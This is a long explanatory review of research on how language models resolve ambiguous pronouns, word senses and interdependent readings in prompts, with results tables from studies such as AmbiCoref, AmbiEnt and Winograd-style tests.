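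Researchers found three groups of attention heads involved in handling references. One group links expressions that refer to the same person or thing, carrying information from "John" to "he" and from "Mary" to "her". Another identifies people or things that can form a group, such as Mary and her sister. The third uses information about the likely referents at the last word of the unfinished sentence and directly affects which pronoun comes next. Like people, the models were more likely to use a plural pronoun for two people than for a person and a bike, and after "Mary and Emma" than after "Mary with Emma".

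This experiment concerns a pronoun the model is about to write, but a model answering a user often has to interpret one the user has already written. The heads that connect "he" with "John" seem relevant to both tasks, but their existence doesn't show that the model will pick the right person when two are plausible.

Distance matters too, as does how prominent the referent is. Zhang, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models*, tested this with texts from earlier experiments on human readers. They measured surprisal, which is

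−log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the next token. A token with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. People tend to read surprising words more slowly, so researchers often compare surprisal with reading times.

In one experiment, 16 texts mentioned something and referred to it again an average of either 5.6 or 15.2 sentences later. Each text's title either drew attention to the thing or didn't. For four of the five models (GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 12B and Mistral 7B), the later mention was most predictable when it was close and the title had drawn attention to the thing, and least predictable when neither was true. The fifth, Mistral 24B, didn't show the full pattern. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B answered nearly all the questions about the referent correctly, so the greater distance didn't necessarily cause mistakes.

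A different experiment used descriptions that fit more than one object. In one example, a mechanic kicks a metal chair and later feels foolish for having kicked "the metal furniture". Human readers find this description harder if the story also mentions another typical piece of furniture, such as a wooden desk, and easier if the original object is typical, such as a chair rather than a stool. None of the five models showed the pattern these two effects predict. All five are small or old by current standards, so newer models may behave differently.

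### The Winograd sentences

In 1972, the computer scientist Terry Winograd published the best-known example of a pronoun whose meaning depends on world knowledge. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. Both groups are plural, and their order and grammatical roles stay the same, so a reader needs to know that city officials might refuse a permit because they fear violence, and might also refuse one to people who call for it.

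In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of such sentences. It was meant to be hard for a program that relied on grammar or word order. Language models have since done well on it, including with few or no examples in the prompt, and Shore and colleagues cite results from as early as 2020.

Some of the success may come from memory, because models train on text from the internet, where many test questions and their answers appear. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites a 2020 study in which accuracy dropped significantly when researchers minimized the overlap between test questions and training text. The test answers for WinoGrande, a larger test in the same style, were kept private, but about 1% of its validation questions, a separate set used during development, still turned up online.

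The test has another limitation for studying ambiguity. Ellinger and Groh (2025) point out in *It Depends* that each sentence has exactly one correct referent, and that common sense is enough to find it. A model can therefore score 100% without ever recognizing that a pronoun is unclear.

### One possible referent or two

Ellinger and Groh tested pronouns with one plausible referent and pronouns with two. In each of their short conversations, the user first asks for one sentence about each of several things, such as a helicopter and a drum. The conversation already includes those sentences, and the user then asks "Why can it fly?" A drum can't fly, so "it" must be the helicopter. In another version, the list is a helicopter, an owl and a drum, so "it" could be the helicopter or the owl.

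The questions covered eight properties, including being sweet, being made of wood and being able to swim. There were 52 clear cases and 227 with two possible referents, each in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Chinese. The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek v3, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model got the plain question and a version that also asked for a response in simple language.

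When two referents were possible, Ellinger and Groh scored the responses as follows:

- A request for more information was always correct.
- A hedged response, such as "If you're referring to the owl...", was correct if it named at least one of the things in the conversation.
- A response that simply answered was correct only if it covered both possible referents.

They also counted "direct" responses, which named both possible referents and nothing else. GPT-4.1 mini graded the responses and agreed with a human on the response type in 98% of 500 English cases.

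All five models were correct on more than 90% of the clear cases, in every language and with both versions of the question. This measure is fairly lenient, because a response could count as correct even if it also discussed the drum. In English, with the plain question, between 69% and 94% of responses mentioned only the thing that fit. In Arabic, when the user asked for simple language, only 21% of Qwen3-32B's responses did.

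The models differed much more when two referents were possible. The table gives the English results.

| Model | Correct, plain question | Direct, plain question | Correct, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 37% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 61% | 4% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14% | 7% | 5% |

The two weakest models usually just explained why one of the things could fly. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B often hedged in English. When the prompt asked for simple language, 97% of responses across all languages just answered the question, compared with 78% when it didn't. Correctness fell in almost every combination of model and language. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B in Arabic, where it rose from 7% to 48%.

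A short answer can be fine, as with the definitions of "bat" for a small child. But "it" is singular, so the user probably means one thing, and explaining only the helicopter doesn't help a user who was asking about the owl.

The order of the list affected which thing a model chose. Ellinger and Groh repeated the English test with every possible order. With the plain question, 47% of the things Llama 3.1 8B selected were last in the list, 36% were first and 17% were in the middle. GPT-4o showed a weaker version of the same pattern. An owl's position in the list has no bearing on whether it can fly, so the models apparently used order of mention when they shouldn't have.

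Telling GPT-4o to reason first didn't solve the problem. Ellinger and Groh told it to resolve the ambiguity with common sense, and to ask the user for clarification if that failed. Its English score on the cases with two referents fell from 81% to 44%, because about half the time it picked one referent and ignored the other. But it improved when the user wanted simple language, perhaps because the new prompt mentioned that the question might be ambiguous.

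### Training a model on unclear pronouns

Ellinger and Groh also trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They used 1,388 pairs. The worse response was usually one of Llama's own mistakes, and the better one was a direct response from another model. Nearly all the pairs were about things that can fly, so the researchers could test whether what the model learned also applied to sweet, hot or wooden things.

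After the training, on cases with two possible referents, excluding those about flying, the share of correct responses across all languages rose from 13% to 96% for the plain question and from 14% to 92% for requests for simple language. The preference for first and last place almost disappeared. The training also helped with words that have several senses. For plain requests in French to define such a word, the share of responses that gave more than one meaning or acknowledged others rose from 15% to 98%. In English, however, the share fell slightly when the request was for simple language.

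The 96% looks less impressive because a model that always requested more information would score 100%. The trained model requested more information in 60% of its responses to the plain question and hedged in another 36%. Only about 41% of all its responses named both possible referents and nothing else.

The training also made the model ask and hedge much more often on the clear cases, where "it" could only be the helicopter. Under the scoring rule, the model was still correct about as often, but a user who has to answer an unnecessary question would probably consider the trained model worse. Almost none of the training pairs came from clear cases, and Ellinger and Groh suggest adding more.

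### Resolving clear references and flagging unclear ones

Shore and colleagues measured how well models can do both at once. They used AmbiCoref, a 2023 dataset with 962 sentences in which a pronoun has one strongly preferred referent and 968 in which it doesn't. For example, in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", "he" is probably Matthew. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", "she" could be either woman.

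In their first experiment, Shore and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B the same instructions as the human participants. For each sentence, the model chose one of five answers: definitely the first person, probably the first person, mostly ambiguous, probably the second person or definitely the second person. Each model answered three times. They then checked how often the answers to the same sentence all matched, and did the same for the human answers.

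| | Same answer, clear sentences | Same answer, ambiguous sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.6% | 9.4% | 12.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 23.6% | 2.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 40.4% | 3.1 points |

People agreed less on the ambiguous sentences than on the unambiguous ones, while the models' consistency barely changed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human answers came from different people and each model's answers came from repeated runs. A model could also be consistent for a good reason, by choosing "mostly ambiguous" every time, but the models' answers hardly changed between the two kinds of sentence either. People chose "mostly ambiguous" much more often for the ambiguous sentences, GPT-4o chose it only slightly more often, and Llama 3.1 chose it often for both kinds.

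The same experiment found a gender difference on the clear sentences. GPT-4o chose the exact expected answer for 52% of the sentences about men and 35% of those about women. Llama 3.1 did so for 48% and 29%, and people did so for 53% and 49%. No sentence included both men and women, so gender could not have been a cue to the referent.

When given just the sentence and a question like "Who wanted to ask a question?", the models did much better on the clear sentences but rarely pointed out that the others were ambiguous. Shore and colleagues tried five ways of raising the possibility that a sentence was ambiguous. In the table, "right" is the share of clear sentences for which the model named the expected person, and "flagged" is the share of ambiguous sentences that it called ambiguous.

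| Addition to the prompt | Llama 3.1: right | Llama 3.1: flagged | GPT-4o: right | GPT-4o: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.7% | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| Say "Ambiguous" if the question is ambiguous | 86.2% | 5.5% | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| Stop and consider whether there is enough context | 61.5% | 44.4% | 37.3% | 89.7% |
| Wait, can the context resolve the ambiguity? | 63.8% | 24.9% | 5.2% | 99.6% |
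| Say "ambiguous" if there is any doubt | 85.4% | 3.5% | 35.5% | 79.9% |
| Consider the possible people step by step | 42.9% | 75.2% | 17.1% | 93.3% |

Neither GPT-4o nor Llama 3.1 scored high on both clear and ambiguous sentences. Once the prompt mentioned that a sentence might be ambiguous, GPT-4o often called it ambiguous, including many sentences that people find clear. The same hint had little effect on Llama 3.1 unless the prompt also made it stop or reason step by step. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, got 42% of the clear sentences right and flagged 73% of the ambiguous ones when the prompt made it stop. When the prompt made it reason step by step, those figures were 36% and 84%.

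People scored far higher, getting 77% of the clear sentences right and flagging 78% of the ambiguous ones, but their scoring was easier. An answer like "probably Matthew" counted as right on a clear sentence and as flagging an ambiguous one. The models couldn't hedge this way in the later prompts, which made them choose between a name and "ambiguous".

The prompt's wording also explains some of the extreme results. Asking whether "the ambiguity here" can be resolved implies that the sentence is ambiguous, and a cooperative model might answer as if it were. Shore and colleagues acknowledge that even the clear sentences aren't perfectly clear. For example, Matthew could have emailed Joshua because Joshua wanted to ask a question and needed Matthew's address. Telling a model to report any doubt can therefore lead it to flag nearly everything.

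The trade-off is still a practical problem. Someone who adds "tell me if anything is ambiguous" to a prompt may get warnings about pronouns that no reader would misunderstand or, with a different model, no warnings.

### Groups and combined objects

Sometimes the right referent isn't mentioned. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, discuss sentences like "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it". "It" could be the engine, the boxcar, or the train they now form. If the verb were "detached", there would be no train to send. An earlier study found that people use "it" more often after "attached" and tend to mean the combined object.

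Dang and colleagues wrote or adapted 44 pairs of such sentences. They first checked which words three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, would produce next if the sentence continued with "sent the". All three gave the combined object a higher probability when the parts were joined than when they were separated. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave it an average probability of 19% when the parts were joined and 5% when they were separated. So the models had some information about the train, even though the sentence never mentioned one.

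Whether they used it depended on the question. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B about "it" in four ways:

- When they asked for a list of all possible referents, the models mentioned the combined object only about 11% of the time. Aya always listed just one of the parts, while Qwen listed both in half the cases.
- When the models had to choose from a list that included the combined object, Aya chose it 37% of the time and Qwen 22%. They rarely chose "any of the above", although this was the best answer.
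- When the researchers asked whether "it" could mean the combined object, both models said yes about 60% of the time. Aya said yes nearly as often when the parts had been separated.
- When the researchers asked whether "it" was ambiguous, both models always said yes.

The answers to the last question were correct, since "it" could refer to either part even after the engineer detached them. The models also recognized 97.7% of clear pronouns as clear, so they weren't simply agreeing. They could identify ambiguity when asked directly, but mostly picked the first object when they had to name a referent.

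The same problem could come up with an office request such as "Attach the cover letter to the report and send it to Dana." Here "it" most likely means the combined document, but a model that links "it" to a single earlier phrase might send only the letter. The experiment can't show how likely this is with a current model, because it tested older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers also didn't ask people the four questions, and people might not have answered them consistently either.

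### Tests on newer models

The best recent results come from *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), which tested more than 40 combinations of models and prompts on 174 uses of "they" in Reddit comments. The models had to decide whether "they" referred to a group, to one specific person, or to nobody in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". Some models could open the discussion each comment came from.

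Kimi K3 interpreted "they" in comments correctly 94.5% of the time, compared with 93.6% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 93.1% for GPT-5 and 91.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. One human participant beat them all, with 95.7% on a smaller set of comments. The most common answer among the language students and self-described English-language experts was correct 86.2% of the time. Kimi K3 was weaker on "they" for one specific person than on plural "they", but not significantly worse than the better human participants.

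These results show that current models can handle ordinary uses of a pronoun whose number is unclear. They don't show what the models do with a truly ambiguous one, because Hartmann removed those cases. A model could also tell that "they" referred to one person without knowing which person.

Some comments made sense only with the earlier discussion. In one, the writer is discouraged to see "them" post on social media without answering a personal email. An earlier comment mentions "an artist", so "them" refers to one person. Hartmann told GPT-5 to open the discussion only when necessary, and it did so for 14 of the 34 comments that needed it. It got 80% of the other 20 right, apparently by guessing from the comment alone. On the comments that needed context, GPT-5 did worse when it could open the discussion than when it couldn't. Long discussions mention many other people, so a model looking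 for the right referent can also find wrong ones.

Descriptions can also be ambiguous when they fit several objects. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person tells a model which of 24 pieces to place. The person sees the finished pattern but not the available pieces, so "the pink spiral piece" may seem precise to them but fit two pieces. The model then has to work out which one they mean, much like the Minecraft builder who misunderstood "the previous one".

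The researchers replayed recorded instructions with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When the models saw pictures of the pieces and placed one, they chose the right piece 53%, 58% and 67% of the time. Written descriptions of the pieces raised GPT-4.1's figure to 66% and GPT-5's to 72%, so some of the errors came from misreading the pictures. GPT-5.5's improvement to 70% wasn't significant.

Poelitz and colleagues then made the task harder by varying how specific the instructions were and whether several of the other pieces resembled the right one or none did. They also asked the models how likely each piece was to be the intended one and calculated the entropy of these probabilities.

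As the instructions went from most detailed to vaguest, errors rose from 0% to 77% and entropy rose from about 1.9 to 4.0 bits. Complete uncertainty among 24 pieces would be about 4.6 bits. The models also held off on placing a piece more often, especially GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Similar pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but had little effect on the models' stated uncertainty. The models often gave most of the probability to the wrong piece. A model that recognized the problem would divide its probability between the similar pieces, such as two pink spirals, which would raise the entropy. With pictures, the models' top choice changed in 38% of cases when similar pieces replaced distinct ones, and 79% of the new choices were among the similar pieces. The models were almost as confident in the new choice as in the old one, and held back no more than before when placing the wrong piece.

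## Why settling one phrase changes the reading of another

A prompt often contains several unclear phrases, and the meaning of one can depend on the meaning of another. *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I observed a colossal mammoth statue on the summit. It's really cool." "Cool" can express approval or describe a low temperature, and "it" can refer to the statue or the summit. If "cool" means cold, "it" is probably the summit. If "cool" expresses approval, "it" is more likely to be the statue, although people admire summits too. Conversely, if the writer explains that "it" is the statue, "cool" almost certainly expresses approval, because people rarely comment on a statue's temperature.

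Neither word is clear enough to settle first and then use to settle the other. A reader has to compare whole combinations, such as an impressive statue, a cold summit and a cold statue, and judge which of them makes the most sense. In terms of probability, if A is a reading of one phrase and B is a reading of another, then

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B once the reader knows that A is right. If this differs from P(B), the probability of B beforehand, then the two readings depend on each other.

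### A worked example

The prompt about the man in the suit who walked into the bank has two unclear phrases. The probabilities below are invented, and "ordinary man" means anyone who isn't a robber.

| | Financial bank | Riverbank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary man | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Robber | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

Without clarification, the riverbank has a probability of 20%. If the user says that the man is a robber, only the second row remains, and the probability of the riverbank drops to zero (0 / 0.2). As Lee and colleagues point out, the user has ruled out the riverbank without mentioning it.

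If the user says that the man is not a robber, only the first row remains. The probability of the riverbank rises from 20% to 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%, because the robber could only have been in a financial bank, and ruling him out removes some of the probability of that sense.

With the same clarification, the probability that the man is an ordinary visitor to a financial bank also rises from 60% to 75%. This is the combination in which he might be making a deposit, so "yes" becomes a better answer to the user's question, even though the riverbank has become more likely too.

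Clarifying "bank" changes the interpretation of the man in the same way. The probability that he is a robber rises from 20% to 25% if it is a financial bank and falls to zero if it is a riverbank.

A program that treated the two phrases as unrelated would multiply their separate probabilities and assign a robber on a riverbank a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The table gives this reading zero, based on knowledge of where robbers usually go. A careful listener would probably use a very small number instead, because the next sentence could mention a getaway boat, and later evidence cannot raise a probability of exactly zero.

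### How phrases can be connected

Settling one ambiguous phrase can change the reading of another because some combinations of readings fit together better than others. *How to marry a star* (Erk and Herbelot, 2020) discusses the sentence "She drew a blade." "Drew" can mean sketched, pulled out or picked at random, and a blade can be a weapon or a piece of grass. Of the six combinations, only pulling out a piece of grass is unlikely. If a user asks for a story that begins with this sentence and is set in a botany class, the blade is probably grass, and she is probably sketching it.

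The readings of two phrases can also be connected because one repeats the other. Suppose a prompt reads, "If the students get £10, they buy books. The students get £10. Do they buy books?" The students could get £10 each or £10 between them. Either way, it is safe to answer yes only if "get £10" means the same thing both times. If the first sentence means £10 each and the second means £10 between them, it doesn't follow that the students buy books.

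In 1995, Reyle, in *On Reasoning with Ambiguities*, used nearly the same example to define correlated ambiguities, which a reader has to settle together. Let a₁ stand for £10 each, a₂ for £10 between them, and b for buying books. If the reader settles the two sentences separately, all they know is

((a₁ → b) or (a₂ → b)) and (a₁ or a₂)

and b doesn't follow from this. If they settle the sentences together, they know

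((a₁ → b) and a₁) or ((a₂ → b) and a₂)

and b follows in both cases.

A repeated word doesn't always keep its sense. Somebody can leave the bank with some cash and then sit on the bank of a river. Reyle also notes that the connection is less certain when a different person asks the question, because that person may have another reading in mind. For example, a user might paste in somebody else's report and ask about "the plant", meaning the factory, when the report also describes the shrubs outside it.

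Sometimes a question only comes up once another has been answered. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, use the example of a request that mentions seniority, which could mean age, rank or the date somebody joined. If "senior" means older in the prompt "List our senior employees, sorted by name," the model needs a minimum age, but if it means higher in rank, the model needs a list of the ranks that count instead.

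This dependence can reduce the number of readings. Suppose a user asks for a list of senior employees, and "senior" can mean only older or higher in rank. The minimum age can be 50 or 60, and the minimum rank can be manager or director. These three choices have eight combinations but produce only four different lists, because the minimum age matters only if "senior" means older, and the minimum rank matters only if it means higher in rank.

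The same prompt also has two unclear phrases with no obvious connection. "Sorted by name" could mean by first name or by surname, and learning that "senior" means older doesn't help to decide. The readings are independent, which means that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

so the user has to clarify both, or the model has to guess. In the bank prompt, by contrast, the single word "robber" can settle everything.

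### Why there are so many combinations, and why most disappear

Each phrase with two readings can double the number of ways to read a prompt, so a prompt with n such phrases has up to 2ⁿ combined readings, or 1,024 for ten phrases. The number grows faster if some phrases have three or more readings.

Usually only some combinations of meanings are plausible. *The Causal Structure of Semantic Ambiguities* (Wang and Sadrzadeh, 2022) gives the example of "pitcher threw". A pitcher can be a jug or a baseball player, and either can throw a shadow, but only the player can throw a ball. That leaves three of the four combinations. All four are possible for "plant bored", because a factory can drill holes or make its workers weary, and a houseplant can be dull or pierce its pot.

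Clear words nearby rule out more combinations. *Trick or Neat* (2025) compares versions of a sentence about a man who saw a woman. "With the telescope" could describe how he saw her or what she had with her. "With the dress" must describe the woman, because nobody sees with a dress, and "with his own eyes" must describe how he saw her. The three sentences have the same grammatical structure, so the difference comes from what the reader knows about telescopes, dresses and eyes.

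A shared topic can settle the meanings of many words at once. "Pitcher", "bat", "plate" and "run" each have at least two senses, which gives at least 16 combinations, but in a report of a baseball game a reader will hardly notice the ambiguity. If the meanings were independent, each word would need its own clue. These connections between words often make a long prompt easier to understand than a short one.

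A reader doesn't have to settle every phrase. In *Co-Indexing Labelled DRSs to Represent and Reason with Ambiguities*, Reyle (1995) discusses a German text in which five software companies buy thirteen computers and then "leihen sie aus", which can mean that they borrow the computers or lend them out. Companies can't borrow computers they already own, so they must be lending them, even though the text doesn't show whether they bought thirteen each or thirteen altogether. A model translating the text into English needs to choose the right verb, but it can leave the number as unclear as it is in German.

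### What goes wrong when a reader settles one phrase at a time

Wang and Sadrzadeh had people rate how plausible each combination was, from 0 (impossible) to 7 (extremely likely). These were typical ratings for "pitcher threw":

| | Threw an object, such as a ball | Threw a shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Jug | 0 | 5 |
| Baseball player | 6 | 5 |

The ratings add up to 16, so dividing each one by 16 gives rough probabilities. A player throwing a ball is the most likely combination, at 6/16, or about 38%.

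Now suppose a program settles each word separately. "Pitcher" is more likely to mean the player (11/16) than the jug (5/16), and "threw" is more likely to mean casting a shadow (10/16) than throwing an object (6/16). Together, these choices give a baseball player casting a shadow, which has a probability of only 5/16 (about 31%) and is not the most likely reading of the phrase.

Settling the words in a fixed order can cause a similar problem. A program that starts with the noun chooses the player, and then chooses the ball because 6 is more than 5. If it starts with the verb, it chooses the shadow, which rules out the most likely combination and leaves a tie between a jug and a player.

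Ratings like these aren't true probabilities. A jug can easily throw a shadow, but people seldom write about it, so in real text the player with the ball would be more likely by a much wider margin. The same mistake can still happen with accurate probabilities when one reading of a word belongs to several fairly likely combinations and the other belongs to a single, more likely one.

Working in order is harmless if the reader keeps all the possibilities open, because

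P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

and both orders give the same result. The problem comes from discarding the less likely readings of the first phrase before considering the second. A language model doesn't have to discard anything while it processes a prompt, but the first words of its answer can commit it to one reading. If the answer starts with "The shadow", the rest will probably be about a shadow, even if a ball would have made more sense overall.

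Erk and Herbelot use a pun to argue that people don't apply clues in a fixed order either. In "The astronomer married the star", the verb calls for a person, so "star" should mean a celebrity. But the word "astronomer" makes people think of a star in the sky. If readers always used the verb first, that second sense would never occur to them and there would be no joke. The two researchers also read the sentence differently from each other. One mainly imagines a wedding with a giant ball of fire, and the other goes back and forth between the two senses.

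They propose that a listener imagines a whole situation that would explain the sentence, and they wrote a small program to show how this could work. In one of their examples, "A player was holding a bat," the verb doesn't settle which kind of bat is meant, because people can hold animals as well as sticks. The program has two topics: baseball, which includes players and wooden bats, and Gothic stories, which include vampires and animal bats. It draws a random mix of the topics, draws a meaning for each word from that mix, and throws away any result that doesn't match the sentence.

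Suppose there are only two equally likely mixes, one with 80% baseball and 20% Gothic, and one the other way around. Only the baseball topic can produce a player, so the program keeps the mostly-baseball mix four times as often as the other at that step. The probability of a wooden bat is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

and the animal has the remaining 32%. The word "player" has changed the reading of "bat" by making one topic more likely. The actual program allowed any mix of the two topics and gave the wooden bat about 75%, or 93% when each sentence kept more strictly to a single topic. Without the topics, the two senses were equally likely. Erk and Herbelot chose the topics and probabilities by hand, so the program demonstrates that the idea is workable, not that people or language models interpret sentences this way.

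### Whether nouns settle verbs or verbs settle nouns

Wang and Sadrzadeh had 25 people rate each of 200 two-word phrases to find out which word has more influence on the other. They compared groups of four phrases made from two nouns and two verbs, such as "the paper bored", "the paper launched", "the plant bored" and "the plant launched".

In this group, the noun strongly affected the reading of the verb. "Bored" in the sense of making people lose interest received 72% of the total rating when the noun was "paper", but only 33% when it was "plant". The verb had less effect on the reading of the noun. "Paper" in the sense of the material received 34% with "bored" and 41% with "launched".

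They then calculated how much of each group's ratings would fit a simple noun-first pattern, in which the choice of noun can affect the verb's reading but not the reverse. For the group above, the figure was about 92%, compared with 61% for the opposite, verb-first pattern. The noun-first figure was above 70% in every group, whether the noun was the subject or the object, and the verb-first figures were generally lower.

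This agrees with eye-tracking studies in which readers settled ambiguous verbs later than ambiguous nouns. But participants in this experiment rated complete phrases with every combination of senses spelled out, so their ratings can't show which word they would normally settle first. If language models follow the same pattern, clarifying a noun in a prompt would usually do more to settle the verb than the other way around. Wang and Sadrzadeh didn't test any models, though they mention BERT as a next step.

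### Tests on language models

Few studies have directly tested how clarifying one phrase changes a language model's reading of another. A simple experiment would add "he was a robber" or "he was a customer" to the bank prompt, collect many continuations of each version, and count how many take place by a river. It would also need a version with an irrelevant detail, such as the color of the suit, to measure how much the count changes when the addition shouldn't matter.

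Lee and colleagues come close, because they clarify the phrases in a prompt in different combinations. But they measure how much the model's answers vary, to calculate how much uncertainty each phrase causes. They don't measure how the model reads the other phrases. Their method also generates the clarifications for each phrase independently, so it can combine the robber with the riverbank, although they mention that the robber practically rules the riverbank out.

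A much larger experiment deals with references. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, wrote a template that mentions two things, such as an apple and a strawberry, and continues in one of three ways:

- One of them is red, and the same one is round.
- One of them is round, and the same one is sweet.
- One of them is sweet, and the other one is red.

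Each sentence makes sense alone, but they can't all be true if only one of the two things has each property. If the apple is the red one, the first sentence implies that it is also the round one, and the second implies that it is the sweet one. But the third then implies that the strawberry is the red one.

The researchers filled in the template with nouns and adjectives from the Simple English Wikipedia to make almost 52 million sets of three sentences. They gave BERT each sentence separately, with a blank in place of the first reference, and recorded how it divided the probability between the two nouns. They checked whether one table of probabilities, like the one for the man and the bank, could account for all three sentences. This was impossible for 0.148% of the sets by one criterion and 71.1% by another. The criteria differ in how they allow for a reference's probabilities changing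 from one sentence to the next. "Quantum-like" refers to mathematics physicists developed for measurements with no such common table, and the result doesn't mean that anything quantum happens inside BERT.

It also shows little about how BERT combines readings. The contradiction was already in the template, and BERT only supplied the probabilities of the two nouns. To meet the stricter criterion, each noun needed a probability between about 42% and 58% in all three sentences, so the 0.148% are mostly cases in which BERT had no clear preference. Because BERT never received the three sentences together, the experiment can't show whether settling one reference would have changed another.

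*A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025) introduced a test in which a model interprets two ambiguous words in a sentence at once, after an instruction such as "You are a bus driver". In a second request, a model sorts each interpretation into one of the word's two main senses. *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (2026) applies the test to five pairs of words, including "bank" and "bat", and switches their order in some trials. Changing the persona from a surgeon to a bus driver may well change which senses the model chooses, but the persona can affect both words directly. To measure how one word affects the other, the researchers would have to fix the sense of "bank" and leave everything else the same.

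These experiments summarize the connection between the two choices with a score from physics. There, a value above 2 rules out some simple explanations of how separate measurements can agree. The score means less for a prompt, because the model receives both words together and one can influence the other. It can also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025), ChatGPT chose joint readings of the phrase "The Animal Acts" 81 times with each of two prompts. The score was 2.25 with one prompt and 3.09 with a more neutral one.

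Dutta and colleagues studied whole conversations in which a simulated user had one reading in mind, answered the model's questions and corrected its wrong assumptions. The more points a request left open, the more wrong assumptions GPT-5.4 made, however it was instructed to handle ambiguity. A request with more open points gives a model more chances to be wrong, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.4 was bad at combining readings.

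They also describe a mistake models sometimes made when a request had several open points, which was to settle one at a time and keep returning to those the user had already settled. In requests for charts, models asked again in different words which data belonged on which axis. Returning to a phrase isn't always a mistake, because one answer can lead to a new question. If a user explains that "senior" means older, it makes sense for the model to ask for the minimum age, but not to ask whether "senior" refers to rank.

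## Whether models notice that a prompt is ambiguous

Noticing an ambiguity can mean several things. Take the earlier request to write "her" a card, where "her" could mean the user's sister or the sister's manager. A model may represent both readings, so that its internal vectors contain information about the ambiguity. It may say that the request is ambiguous when asked. Or it may point out the ambiguity unprompted, for example by asking who the card is for. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, and studies with seemingly conflicting results on whether models notice ambiguity have often tested different abilities.

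### AmbiEnt

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 pairs of English sentences, in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. Listing every meaning of a sentence can be impractical, so they defined ambiguity by its effect on what the sentence implies. The first sentence of a pair can imply the second, contradict it or leave it open, and a pair counts as ambiguous if more than one of these labels is plausible. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if it means they are married to each other, but leaves the question open if it only means that each of them has a spouse. About 35% of the pairs are ambiguous, and for these the dataset includes a rewritten sentence for each reading.

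Ordinary readers can see these ambiguities. When nine crowdworkers each had to choose one label for an ambiguous pair, they hardly agreed (Fleiss' kappa was 0.12). When they labeled the rewritten versions, kappa rose to 0.67.

Liu and colleagues then told six models that a pair was ambiguous, showed them four solved examples, and had them write out the readings and label each one. On a sample of 50 pairs, crowdworkers judged GPT-4's answers correct 32% of the time, compared with about 90% for the dataset's own rewrites. The other five models did worse. These results measure how well models explain an ambiguity they have been told about, so they don't show whether models would notice one on their own.

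GPT-4 also did poorly on true-or-false questions about a given reading. It answered 63% correctly, when guessing would give 50%. For 76% of the pairs of readings, its answers contradicted each other: it marked as true that the sentence may mean either one, that it can only mean the first, and that it can only mean the second.

Another test looked at the probabilities a model gives to text. Let a be the ambiguous sentence, d a rewrite with only one of its readings, and c a continuation that the model produced after d. Liu and colleagues calculated

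log P(c | d) − log P(c | a)

and averaged it over 100 continuations. The result is small if the continuation is almost as likely after the ambiguous sentence as after the clear one. A model passed if the result was smaller for every true reading than for a distractor, which was the same sentence with one noun changed, such as "library" in place of "school".

Google's FLAN-T5 passed 81% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance, yet crowdworkers judged none of the readings it wrote out to be correct. This could mean that a model can represent several readings without being able to describe them. But a model could also pass without representing both readings of a sentence about a school, simply because a text about a library would be surprising after it.

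Models from 2024 still did poorly on AmbiEnt. Shore and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B flagged at most 21% of the ambiguous cases in a sample of 62 pairs. *Trick or Neat* reports that four smaller models correctly judged whether examples were ambiguous for between 30% and 70% of AmbiEnt. About 65% of the dataset is unambiguous, so a model that called every example unambiguous would do nearly as well as the best of the four.

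### Asking a model whether a sentence is ambiguous

The main experiment in *Trick or Neat* tested whether a model's judgment changes when it should. The researchers started with 40 ambiguous sentences, including the one about the man who saw the woman with the telescope, and made about 1,500 variants. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps the sentence ambiguous, but replacing it with "book" doesn't. Other variants reversed the word order or used a rhyming word, such as "gyroscope". Some of the original sentences contained a word with two senses, and others were ambiguous only in sound, like "ice cream" and "I scream".

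The table shows how often each model correctly answered whether a sentence was ambiguous, averaged over eight prompts.

| Model | Structure | Word senses | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 49% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 41% | 65% |
| Llama 3 | 46% | 36% | 70% |
| Gemma 7B | 53% | 27% | 25% |

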